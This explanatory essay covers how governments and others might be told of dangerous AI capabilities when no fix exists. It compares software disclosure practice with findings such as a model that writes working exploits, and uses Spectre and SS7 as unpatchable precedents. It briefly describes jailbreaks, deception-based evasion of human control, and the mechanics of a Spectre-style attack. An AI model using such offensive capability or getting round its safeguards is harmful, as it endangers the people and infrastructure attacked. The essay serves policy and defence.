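# Notifying governments of dangerous AI capabilities when no fix exists

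## Coordinated disclosure and dangerous AI capabilities

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, and publishing only after a fix or an agreed date. Software companies and security researchers have worked this way for decades. AI developers now face a related problem, with no settled procedure, when a test shows that a model can seriously help cause large-scale harm, for example by breaking into corporate networks unaided or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. Such evidence is a capability finding. There is a strong case for telling a government about it, but the software procedure depends on a fix being on the way, and a dangerous capability often has no fix.

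### An ordinary software disclosure

News of a flaw helps both attackers and defenders, so much depends on who can act on it first. If the finder publishes immediately, a practice called full disclosure, attackers learn a method before users have a fix to install. Permanent silence leaves users exposed to anyone who later finds the same flaw, and reduces the pressure on the maker to repair it. Coordinated disclosure is a middle course between these two approaches. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe it as a compromise that emerged from a long struggle between researchers and vendors.

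The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. The steps below follow CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

1. A finder discovers the flaw.
2. The finder, or someone acting as reporter, tells the vendor, meaning the company or project that maintains the product. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can take the report too, which helps when several vendors share the flaw.
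3. The vendor checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. The vendor writes and tests a patch or, failing that, a workaround.
5. The vendor, the reporter or the coordinator publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and the remedy.
6. The deployers, meaning the people who run the software, install the patch.

The embargo is the silence between the private report and the advisory. It usually lasts weeks or months.

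A flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, went from report to advisory in four days. On 29 November 2025, Lachlan Davidson reported through Meta's bug bounty scheme that an attacker could run code on other people's servers without logging in. According to React (2025), Meta's researchers confirmed the flaw the next day. By 1 December there was a fix, and the React team had begun working with hosting companies to test it and put temporary protections in place. On 3 December the team released patched versions and an advisory that gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and listed the versions to replace. The team withheld further technical detail until the fix had spread.

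*React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) reports that working exploit code began circulating publicly about 30 hours after the announcement. The US government's list of flaws under active attack, reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE, gave 12 December as the due date for action and noted use in ransomware campaigns. Even a well-run disclosure can leave defenders racing attackers, but in this case defenders could protect their systems because a fix was available from 3 December.

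### What changes when the finding is a capability

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and turn them into working attacks when a user told it to (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned the flaws it found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to run code on someone else's machine, left it overnight, and had a complete exploit in the morning.

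The steps that worked for React do not fit this finding, partly because there is no faulty line of code to fix. Anthropic did not set out to train a model to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at patching flaws. A developer that tried to remove the dangerous capability would probably also lose much of what its customers pay for.

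A developer can mitigate the risk by limiting who uses the model, though this doesn't remove the capability. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. In September, OpenAI similarly said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

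The people at risk are different too. React's advisory went to React's users, who were both in danger and able to act. A model like Mythos Preview endangers people who run operating systems, browsers and servers, which is nearly everyone. Most of them are not Anthropic's customers, so a notice to those customers would miss them. If it did reach them, it could prompt them to install updates faster, but it could not provide an update that removes the threat.

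Checking the finding is also harder. Meta needed a day to confirm Davidson's report, and an automatic tool can check whether the memory errors that Carlini and colleagues concentrated on are real. (When they sent Firefox 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, all 112 were real.) A capability is a matter of degree, and the result depends on the test, so an official has to interpret an estimate rather than reproduce a bug. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier models, ran its own trials of Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up over earlier ones in a field that was already advancing quickly. The model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises and took over a simulated corporate network, a 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's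 *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. But the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the test could not show whether the model could take over a network that had them.

There is also no agreement on what counts as a dangerous capability. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) borrows its definition from a 2023 US executive order. The definition covers strong performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by automating cyberattacks on a wide range of targets, or by evading human control through deception. Many of the experts interviewed for the paper independently complained that definitions like this are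 too vague. The vagueness can lead a company that fears liability for staying quiet to report everything and overwhelm the recipient, while a company unsure whether the law protects its report may withhold it.

A less obvious difference is who finds the problem. Davidson was an outsider and could have gone public if Meta had failed to act on the report. A developer testing an unreleased model is finder, reporter and vendor at once, and nobody outside the company need know that there is anything to disclose. The threat of publication, which does much to make software vendors act on reports, is therefore missing unless an outside tester has found the same capability.

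Of the problems in AI security, jailbreaks most resemble ordinary software vulnerabilities. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round the safeguards (refusals, filters and access limits) that stop users from drawing on a capability the model has. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that the obstacle is the lack of a safe way to report one. They are probably right that the disclosure procedure used for software would suit jailbreaks well. But blocking a jailbreak leaves the capability intact, so another technique could still give users access to it.

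### Weaknesses that a model discovers

Mythos Preview also produced thousands of results that do fit the software procedure. These are discovered weaknesses, meaning flaws the model has found in something outside itself, such as an operating system or a cipher.

One of the bugs had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When data arrives over the internet with pieces missing, the receiving computer can acknowledge the pieces it has, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD's code checked where each acknowledged range ended but not where it began. Carlini and colleagues explain that an attacker could send a starting value about 2³¹ away from the true one, making a 32-bit subtraction overflow. The system then treated the value as both below the gap and above everything acknowledged so far, which should be impossible. It deleted the only entry in its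 list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. Anyone could do this remotely to any OpenBSD machine that answered connections. The search that found the bug took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

OpenBSD has since patched the flaw, but no software maintainer can remove Mythos Preview's ability to find such flaws. Anthropic found both the flaw and the ability in the same few weeks of testing, yet they need to be reported to different recipients. The OpenBSD project needed the details of its bug and had little use for an assessment of the model's general abilities. A government deciding how to protect hospitals or power grids needs that assessment far more than the details of any single bug.

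Repairs can be slow even when there is a maintainer to notify. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Its models had by then produced 37,966 candidates, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94 percent of those as valid. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it reports. The patch count probably understates progress, since patches take time and 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Even so, a procedure designed for people like Davidson, with one flaw to report, is struggling to keep up with this volume.

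Some discovered weaknesses have no patch in the usual sense either. In July 2026 Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither result affected any system in use. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI together announced weaknesses that do affect systems in use, which both companies had reported to the US government before telling the public. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics of some of the cryptography protecting the internet. Because the mathematics can't be corrected, the remedy is to move to different cryptography, which takes years.

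A developer can announce a capability while keeping the weaknesses secret, up to a point. Carlini and colleagues described what Mythos Preview could do when more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, and they withheld the details of those flaws. They instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each hidden document. A hash does not reveal the document, but once the document is public, anyone can check that it matches the hash and that Anthropic already had it when it published the hash. The hashes let outsiders hold the company to its claims later but do not help them judge those claims at the time of the announcement.

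### Who could receive the news

When someone other than the developer discovers a dangerous capability, the developer is the natural party to notify. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, is one of several third-party evaluators that may notice such a capability before release. The developer can delay the model, strengthen its safeguards or restrict access within days, but it cannot defend the power grid.

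A government testing institute can repeat the test, compare the result with other developers' models and warn the rest of government. Britain's institute is UK AISI, and the US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 NIST announced agreements under which CAISI tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In September President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and the body's official page is now headed NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its listed duties include unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and coordination with the defence,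 energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Specialist agencies know the systems that need defending. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), responsible for US civilian cyber defence, maintains the list that included the due date for the React flaw. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects classified US networks and also breaks foreign codes. It can judge a cryptographic weakness better than almost anyone. It has a reason to get the weakness fixed, but it could also exploit the weakness while it remains secret, and a finder has to take both into account.

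Other developers may already have the same capability in their models, or be a few months from it. A warning lets them test for it and build safeguards before they release anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement for sharing such information among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this kind of continuing exchange from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated government body, so a company could share a lot of information with other developers without filing any incident reports.

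In software disclosure, the public is told last, so that users can install the patch. The case for telling the public is weaker when no patch exists, but an announcement still lets organisations bring forward upgrades they had put off, outside researchers test the claim, and voters question whether the developer should be building the system at all. However, attackers also learn from it, at a minimum, that the capability is possible.

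O'Brien and colleagues propose connecting these recipients through a central coordinator, which would receive reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", mainly government agencies, as early as possible before anything becomes public. In one of their worked examples, a hacking capability is found before release, and developers and the US government use it to protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview in 2026, but ran the effort itself.

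In software, CERT/CC treats the deployment of patches or mitigations as the end of the disclosure process, and nearly every earlier step follows from that. The vendor hears first and gets the full details because it has to write the patch. The public waits because it has nothing to install yet. When a dangerous AI capability has no fix, there must be another basis for deciding who should hear of it, in what order, in how much detail, and what should end the confidentiality period.

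## Embargo deadlines, patches and the threat of publication

In software, an embargo usually ends at a deadline. The finder tells the vendor at the outset when the details will become public, and publishes on that date even if no patch is ready. CERT/CC allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, allows 90. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys bug reports from independent researchers and passes them to vendors, allows 120.

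### The deadlines and their exceptions

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* and the Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* differ most in what happens when a patch is early, late or missing.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero | Zero Day Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 45 days from the first report | 90 days from the report to the vendor | 120 days, if the vendor answers |
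| Patch arrives early | Day 45, or another date negotiated with the vendor | Details follow 30 days after the patch | No fixed waiting period |
| Patch arrives late | Publication goes ahead, with more time for hard changes | Day 120 if the patch comes within 14 extra days, otherwise day 90 | Extensions only in rare circumstances |
| Patch never arrives | Publication on day 45 | Full details on day 90 | A limited advisory with ways to reduce the risk |
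| Attackers already use the flaw | Probably sooner | 7 days, with up to 3 days' grace | 30 days, for a critical flaw whose first patch was faulty |

Project Zero's extra 30 days give users time to install the patch before attackers can read how the flaw works. If a vendor ships a patch on day 47, the details come out on day 77. In 2020 the team tried publishing on day 90 no matter how early the patch came. It adopted the current rule to get flaws fixed sooner (Willis, 2021).

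ZDI may publish even if a vendor ignores its emails. After two unanswered attempts, it may look for an intermediary, and if that also fails, it may publish 15 business days after it first contacted the vendor.

CERT/CC is the most flexible. It expects to wait longer when a fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Before publishing, it may also inform people who cannot write the patch but could be harmed by the flaw, including operators of critical national infrastructure.

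In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero also publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) hopes this will help companies that build on other companies' components, such as phone makers that use another firm's chip drivers. These companies often pick up a fix long after it exists. Willis also says the notices contain nothing that would materially help attackers find the flaw. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the pressure on vendors but noted that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. The trial was still running in November 2026.

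### Publication as leverage

A vendor has a reason to put off writing a patch, because it pays for the work while its customers suffer most of the damage if attackers strike first. Publication makes delay worse for the vendor, since customers and journalists learn that the product is unsafe and attackers learn where to look. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007) found that a vendor's shares lost about 0.6 percent on average when a flaw became public, and more if there was no patch yet.

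The finder can publish without anyone's permission, which makes the threat credible. Childs (2023), in *Adventures in Disclosure*, gives the Zero Day Initiative's view that disclosure is what gets vendors to act. Setting the publication date in advance spares the finder from arguing over every case and lets the vendor plan.

This arrangement grew out of a long dispute. For most of the 1990s, CERT/CC generally stayed silent until the vendor had a fix, and some vendors took years. Researchers who lost patience turned to full disclosure on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, sometimes including working attack code. In October 2000, CERT/CC told Bugtraq's readers that it would now publish vulnerabilities after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, complained to Government Technology that this still favoured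 attackers, who did not need 45 days, though he thought CERT/CC would be criticised whatever it did.

When ZDI later introduced a six-month deadline, vendors had left about 120 of its reports unfixed, some for as long as three years, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. Project Zero relaxed its 90-day deadline in 2015 by adding a grace period, after a dispute over its publication of flaws in Apple and Microsoft products whose 90 days had run out, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported.

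### A model of the best publication date

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, ask how long the embargo should be. A public-spirited coordinator such as CERT/CC chooses when to publish, and a vendor then chooses when to release a patch. In simplified notation, the quantities are:

- *T*, the day on which the coordinator publishes;
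- *τ*, the day on which the vendor releases a patch;
- *C(τ)*, the vendor's cost of having a patch ready by day *τ*, which falls as the vendor takes longer;
- *F(t)*, the probability that attackers have found the flaw for themselves by day *t*;
- *θ(τ, T)*, the expected damage to customers;
- *λ*, the fraction of that damage which the vendor feels, for example through lost sales.

The vendor minimises *C(τ) + λθ(τ, T)*. The coordinator wants to minimise *C(τ) + θ(τ, T)*, which counts the damage in full. Because *λ* is less than 1, a vendor with no deadline typically patches later than is best for society.

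Suppose that attackers who know of a flaw cause damage of *d* a day until the patch arrives. During the embargo, each extra day of delay adds expected damage of *d × F(τ)*, where *F(τ)* is the probability that attackers have already found the flaw. Once the deadline passes and the flaw is published, they all know of it, so each extra day adds the full *d*. The vendor bears a fraction *λ* of this damage, so its expected loss per day of delay rises from *λdF(τ)* to *λd* at publication.

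In an invented example, *d* is $100,000, *λ* is 0.2, and there is a 10 percent chance that attackers know about the flaw by day 45. A day's delay costs the vendor $2,000 just before publication and $20,000 just after. If finishing a day sooner costs $5,000, the vendor will take the full 45 days but no longer. If it costs $30,000, the vendor will miss the deadline, and a shorter deadline would expose users for longer without making the patch arrive sooner.

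Arora, Telang and Xu conclude that the coordinator should allow less time than the vendor would like, and that under the best deadline the vendor sometimes releases the patch exactly when the embargo ends. They also find that a longer embargo does not always produce a better patch. In their model, the coordinator deals with one vendor and knows a good deal about its costs. Real coordinators rarely know so much, which may be why they set round-number deadlines and allow exceptions.

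### Whether deadlines speed up patches

Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested the main prediction in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Open-source projects patched faster than commercial vendors, and severe flaws were patched sooner. The effect of publication is large, although the study was observational and the flaws that became public early may have differed in other ways.

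The Zero Day Initiative also reports that cutting its disclosure deadline from 180 days to 120 helped reduce the time vendors took to release patches, but it gives no figures, and vendors may have been getting faster anyway.

As a rougher check, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page shows that by 3 November 2026 vendors had resolved 57 of the flaws reported that year, 54 of them within 90 days and half within 42. At least six others had passed their deadline unfixed, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Vendors can evidently meet the deadline in most cases. However, the data include no comparison group without a deadline, and for 46 of the 57 resolved flaws the page lists the date when the first user's device was protected as unknown.

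Deadlines can also hurt the users they are meant to protect. In *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Microsoft's Chris Betz complained that Google had published a Windows flaw two days before the scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Publishing early had no obvious benefit for users.

The reply is that a policy should be judged by its effects across many flaws. The security firm modzero, whose FAQ borrows heavily from Project Zero's, argues in its *Disclosure Policy* that pressure for prompt fixes leaves attackers less time overall. CERT/CC adds that silence is rarely an option, because finders who see no responsible route to publication often publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

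Evidence on attacks is more mixed than evidence on patches. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang (2006) found that patching a publicly known flaw reduced attacks on it, but patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, presumably because the patch showed attackers where to look. So although deadlines very probably lead to earlier patches, their effect on total harm depends on how quickly users install the patches.

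### AI-found bugs in 2026

AI has given maintainers more reports to deal with, which is a reason to lengthen embargo deadlines, but it also lets attackers exploit a flaw sooner, which is a reason to shorten them.

Anthropic's count of one known patch for every eight reports to open-source projects is one example of the first problem. PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, is another. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, its security team disclosed 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The team uses AI to sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

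Many maintainers are volunteers. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises them to acknowledge a report quickly, promise only what they can deliver, and agree on a timeline with the reporter. In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, a volunteer's *C(τ)* is high and *λ* may be close to zero, since there are no sales to lose. A strict deadline may therefore do little to speed up a patch, and mainly set the date when the volunteer's users become exposed.

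Public bodies are also short of capacity. In May 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity ratings and other data to published flaws, marked 29,000 backlogged entries as "Not Scheduled", according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). The same week, CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch a flaw in Ivanti's device-management software. The database had fallen behind well before Mythos Preview, so AI explains only part of the backlog.

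The second problem, faster exploitation, undermines the 30 days that Project Zero gives users after a patch, which help most when attackers struggle to work out the flaw from the patch. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, reports Dusch, the PHP Foundation's AI security engineer, as saying that anyone can now turn a patch, or even a compiled program, into an attack much faster than before. The security company VulnCheck takes the stricter position that a published patch counts as public disclosure. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, updated in March 2026, allows 120 days with no extensions, cut to 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. CERT/CC, Project Zero and ZDI have kept their main deadlines at 45, 90 and 120 days.

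### The PHP leak of October 2026

These pressures combined in PHP's emergency fixes of October 2026. In the worse of two flaws, if a request hit PHP's memory limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. On some common servers, an attacker could use this to run code without logging in.

A developer working for the PHP Foundation had seen the first signs in 2024. Every fix the security team considered had a serious drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus but could not agree, and the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

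On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August. Fixing the flaw became the Foundation's top security priority, and the patch came out 71 days after Calif's report. In 2024 only people on the PHP side knew about the flaw, and none of them was going to publish it. By August 2026 outsiders knew too, and they had proof of how bad it was, which nobody had in 2024. Their power to publish therefore does not fully explain the difference in response. Still, the case shows how a serious problem can be left unresolved when only the organisation responsible for it knows.

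PHP distributes source code, and most users get the finished program from someone else, such as Debian, Red Hat or a hosting company. All of these suppliers needed the patch early so that their users could update as soon as the flaw became public. By October, close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo, according to PHP Foundation board member Nils Adermann, quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026).

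The flaws stayed secret until around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release, when their identification numbers began to circulate with a wrong severity score and no technical details. In *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, Poireault (2026) traces them to a post on the forum Hacker News. The user responsible later said they had not known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

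The PHP team brought the release forward by a day. Constantin (2026) explains in *A structural failure* that the team could not publish at once because distributors were still packaging the fix. At about 20:00 Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack working, and copies spread after it deleted the original. Meanwhile, the EU's and Britain's cybersecurity agencies told organisations to prepare for a patch that was not yet public. The EU agency advised those that could not patch at once to consider isolating exposed applications until a fix was available.

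The last breach of the embargo was deliberate. At 07:41 on 21 October, more than six hours before the new release time, the software supplier Chainguard published builds containing the fix, which let anyone study it while most users were still waiting. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said other security vendors had confirmed attacks in the wild and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. He also pointed out that the flaw was easy to find. After a hint that something was coming in PHP, Chainguard had found it in one evening with its own tools, an AI model and a basic prompt.

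Adermann replied that people had only been probing, and that nobody had confirmed a working attack. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that no embargo could survive if probing were enough to end it, because someone is always probing. That seems right. The PHP team had itself reserved the right to release early if attacks appeared, so the dispute was over who could decide whether they had. But Lorenc had reason to worry. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches. This was three days before the public leak, so whoever made the attempt had either heard about the flaw privately or found it independently.

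The damage was smaller than many feared. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports mass activity soon after the release, but by 26 October SC Media UK knew of successful attacks only on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. Cisco's Talos team estimates that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive the patch (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*), and PHP's own fixes do not cover versions older than 8.2.

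### When no patch can arrive

A deadline works by making the vendor patch faster. If no patch is possible, the time to patch, *τ*, stays infinite whatever the deadline *T* is. Publication still embarrasses the vendor, but the embarrassment can no longer lead to a fix for users.

When a deadline cannot bring a patch sooner, each extra day of silence prevents expected damage of *d × (1 − F(T))*, because attackers who have not found the flaw stay unaware of it for another day. By this calculation, the coordinator's best policy is to stay silent until attackers almost certainly know about the flaw. A 90-day deadline would only set the date on which the remaining attackers learn of it.

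Publication can still be justified if other people could act on the news. PHP users without a patch could change a setting or disconnect a server, and ZDI promises to publish workarounds when a vendor will not fix a flaw. If a remedy is slow instead of impossible, silence can give people time to prepare, as in the roughly seven-month embargo on the processor flaw Spectre. Outside pressure could also lead an AI developer to restrict access to a dangerous model or delay its release, but a third-party evaluator that knows of the finding may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

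## Flaws without a patch: Spectre and SS7

Security researchers have dealt with unpatchable flaws before. Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, came from the way processors were designed, and updates could not change the design of chips already in use. SS7, the signalling system telephone networks use to exchange instructions, is insecure because its designers assumed that everyone connected to it could be trusted. These flaws could only be mitigated. Spectre and Meltdown stayed secret for seven months while a few companies prepared mitigations, whereas SS7's weaknesses have been public since 2008.

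### How a processor leaks secrets

A processor works much faster than the memory it reads from. When a program reaches a decision, such as "continue if this number is below 10", the number may not have arrived from memory yet. Instead of waiting, the processor predicts the outcome, usually from how the same decision went before, and starts the work that would follow. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path.

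However, data fetched during the discarded work stays in the cache, a small store that the processor can read very quickly. The survey *SoK* (2021) explains how this gives away secrets, using a program that checks whether a requested position lies inside a list. With illustrative numbers, the attack goes like this:

1. The attacker requests valid positions many times, so the processor comes to predict that the check will pass.
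2. The attacker requests a position far outside the list, where the program keeps a password.
3. Before the check finishes, the processor reads one byte of the password and uses it to choose which of 256 entries to fetch from a second table. If the byte is 83, it fetches entry 83.
4. The check fails and the processor undoes the work, but entry 83 is still in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read of each entry. Entry 83 comes back fastest, so the byte is 83.

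*Spectre Attacks* (2018) demonstrated that attacks of this kind could let one program read all of another's memory. The attack also worked in JavaScript, the language of web pages, so visiting a malicious site could be enough to expose data in memory.

Meltdown was simpler and did not depend on a software bug. On most Intel processors of the time, an ordinary program could speculatively read memory belonging to the kernel, the core of the operating system, before the processor enforced the rule against doing so.

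### What the mitigations cost

Operating system makers could block Meltdown by hiding nearly all of the kernel's memory from ordinary programs, though this slowed switching between programs and the kernel. Spectre was harder to block because it exploits speculation, which modern processors rely on for so much of their speed that turning it off was impractical. Programmers can insert an instruction that makes the processor wait at a risky check, but they have to find every risky check first. Browser makers made their clocks less precise, which makes it harder to time the cache. CERT/CC said browser measures like this make an attack more difficult, but did not claim that they prevent it. *Spectre Attacks* concluded that a sound solution would require new processor designs.

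The slowdown depended heavily on the workload. Intel's own server tests in January 2018 found a loss of 0 to 2 percent on standard computing benchmarks and up to 25 percent in one storage test. Further slowdowns followed as researchers found more variants, including Foreshadow in August 2018 and a group called Microarchitectural Data Sampling in May 2019. In 2023, *Penetrating Shields* described the known speculative attacks as a "plethora". The ETH Zurich researchers who found Retbleed, a 2022 variant, reported that mitigating it slowed systems by up to 14 percent on AMD processors and 39 percent on Intel ones. Each mitigation addressed particular ways of exploiting speculative execution, which processors continued to use.

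### Seven months without the US government

Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported the flaws to the chip designers Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017, according to Horn (2018). Project Zero's usual 90-day disclosure deadline would have fallen on 30 August. AMD later told Congress that Google had extended the deadline twice, finally to 9 January 2018.

The embargo broke a few days early, largely because the developers of Linux work in public. In late 2017 they rushed through a major change to how the kernel handles memory, without fully explaining why. On 26 December an AMD engineer proposed exempting AMD's chips from the change and mentioned speculative memory access when explaining why. The Register, a technology news site, reported the flaw on 2 January, and the companies disclosed it the next day.

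By then much of the industry knew about the flaws, including Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and a number of Chinese companies. US-CERT, the US government's cyber warning team, didn't know until Intel told it on 3 January, after The Register's reports had begun to circulate, according to techpartner.news' *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to seven companies asking who had proposed the embargo, when they had notified US-CERT and CERT/CC, and how the secrecy had affected critical infrastructure, SecurityWeek reported. Intel replied that it had seen no indication that anyone had exploited the flaws (Government Technology's *Intel Confirms Security Flaws Were Kept Quiet for Security Purposes*), and it therefore saw no need to share them with US authorities, Global News reported. Google said it had left it to the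 chipmakers to decide whether to tell the authorities. At a Senate hearing in July 2018, Senator John Thune said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before publication, and that no vendor had asked CERT/CC to help coordinate, according to MeriTalk.

Intel's reason was weak because a lack of known attacks was poor evidence that there had been none. The researchers who found the flaws warned that an attack would probably leave no trace in ordinary logs. Attackers could also have found the flaws independently, as three teams did with Meltdown and two did with Spectre. In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, *F(t)*, the probability that attackers have found the flaw for themselves, may have been rising quickly. Even if no attack had happened, officials could have used the time to work out which government systems shared processors with strangers and to prepare for a large, disruptive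 round of updates.

A lack of warning can lead to impractical advice. CERT/CC's first public note advised users to replace their processors, which would have fully fixed the problem but wasn't feasible for almost everyone. CERT/CC soon changed its advice to installing updates. Some of the updates were faulty, and on 22 January Intel told customers to stop installing one that made computers restart unexpectedly. Thune and Representative Greg Walden later wrote that failing to give timely notice to companies that need to test patches can significantly increase the risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*.

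Senator Bill Nelson complained that Intel had told Chinese customers before the US government (Bay News 9, 2018). Witnesses at the July hearing thought those customers had probably passed the news to Chinese officials, according to i360Gov's *The Chinese Government Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs*. They also said there was no good way to coordinate a major fix worldwide while excluding the Chinese government. This is a difficult problem because Chinese cloud companies also had users to protect.

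Telling a few officials at US-CERT would have added little to the danger of a leak, because so many companies were already inside the embargo. Intel still had some reason for caution, since every extra recipient makes a leak more likely and some parts of the US government would have had an interest in using the flaws for spying. Secrecy also created temptations inside the companies. Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, sold millions of dollars' worth of shares on 29 November 2017, and two senators asked for an investigation (Senator Jack Reed's *Senators Urge SEC, DOJ to Investigate Intel CEO’s Stock Sales*).

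### A telephone system built on trust

SS7 dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when fairly few telephone companies, many of them state monopolies, exchanged signals. These signals set up calls, deliver texts and find phones that have moved to another network. When a French customer travels to Brazil, for example, the Brazilian network sends the French one a message that the phone has arrived, and the French network then directs calls and texts there.

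The weakness is that SS7 has no built-in way to prove who sent a message. Anyone who can get onto the signalling network can ask where a phone is, or falsely announce that it has arrived somewhere else and receive its texts. An operator can't simply refuse such messages, because genuine roaming depends on them. Diameter, the protocol that does the same job in newer networks, has similar weaknesses, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Requests Comment on Implementation of Measures* (2024). (The FCC, the Federal Communications Commission, regulates US telephone companies.)

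Getting onto the network has not been very hard. Operators route signals using addresses called global titles, and some rented theirs out. Commsrisk, a telecoms trade site, says poor checks on who was using each title let outsiders query networks for data about phone users. It adds that journalists have linked such misuse to several crimes, including the 2022 murder of the Mexican journalist Fredid Román.

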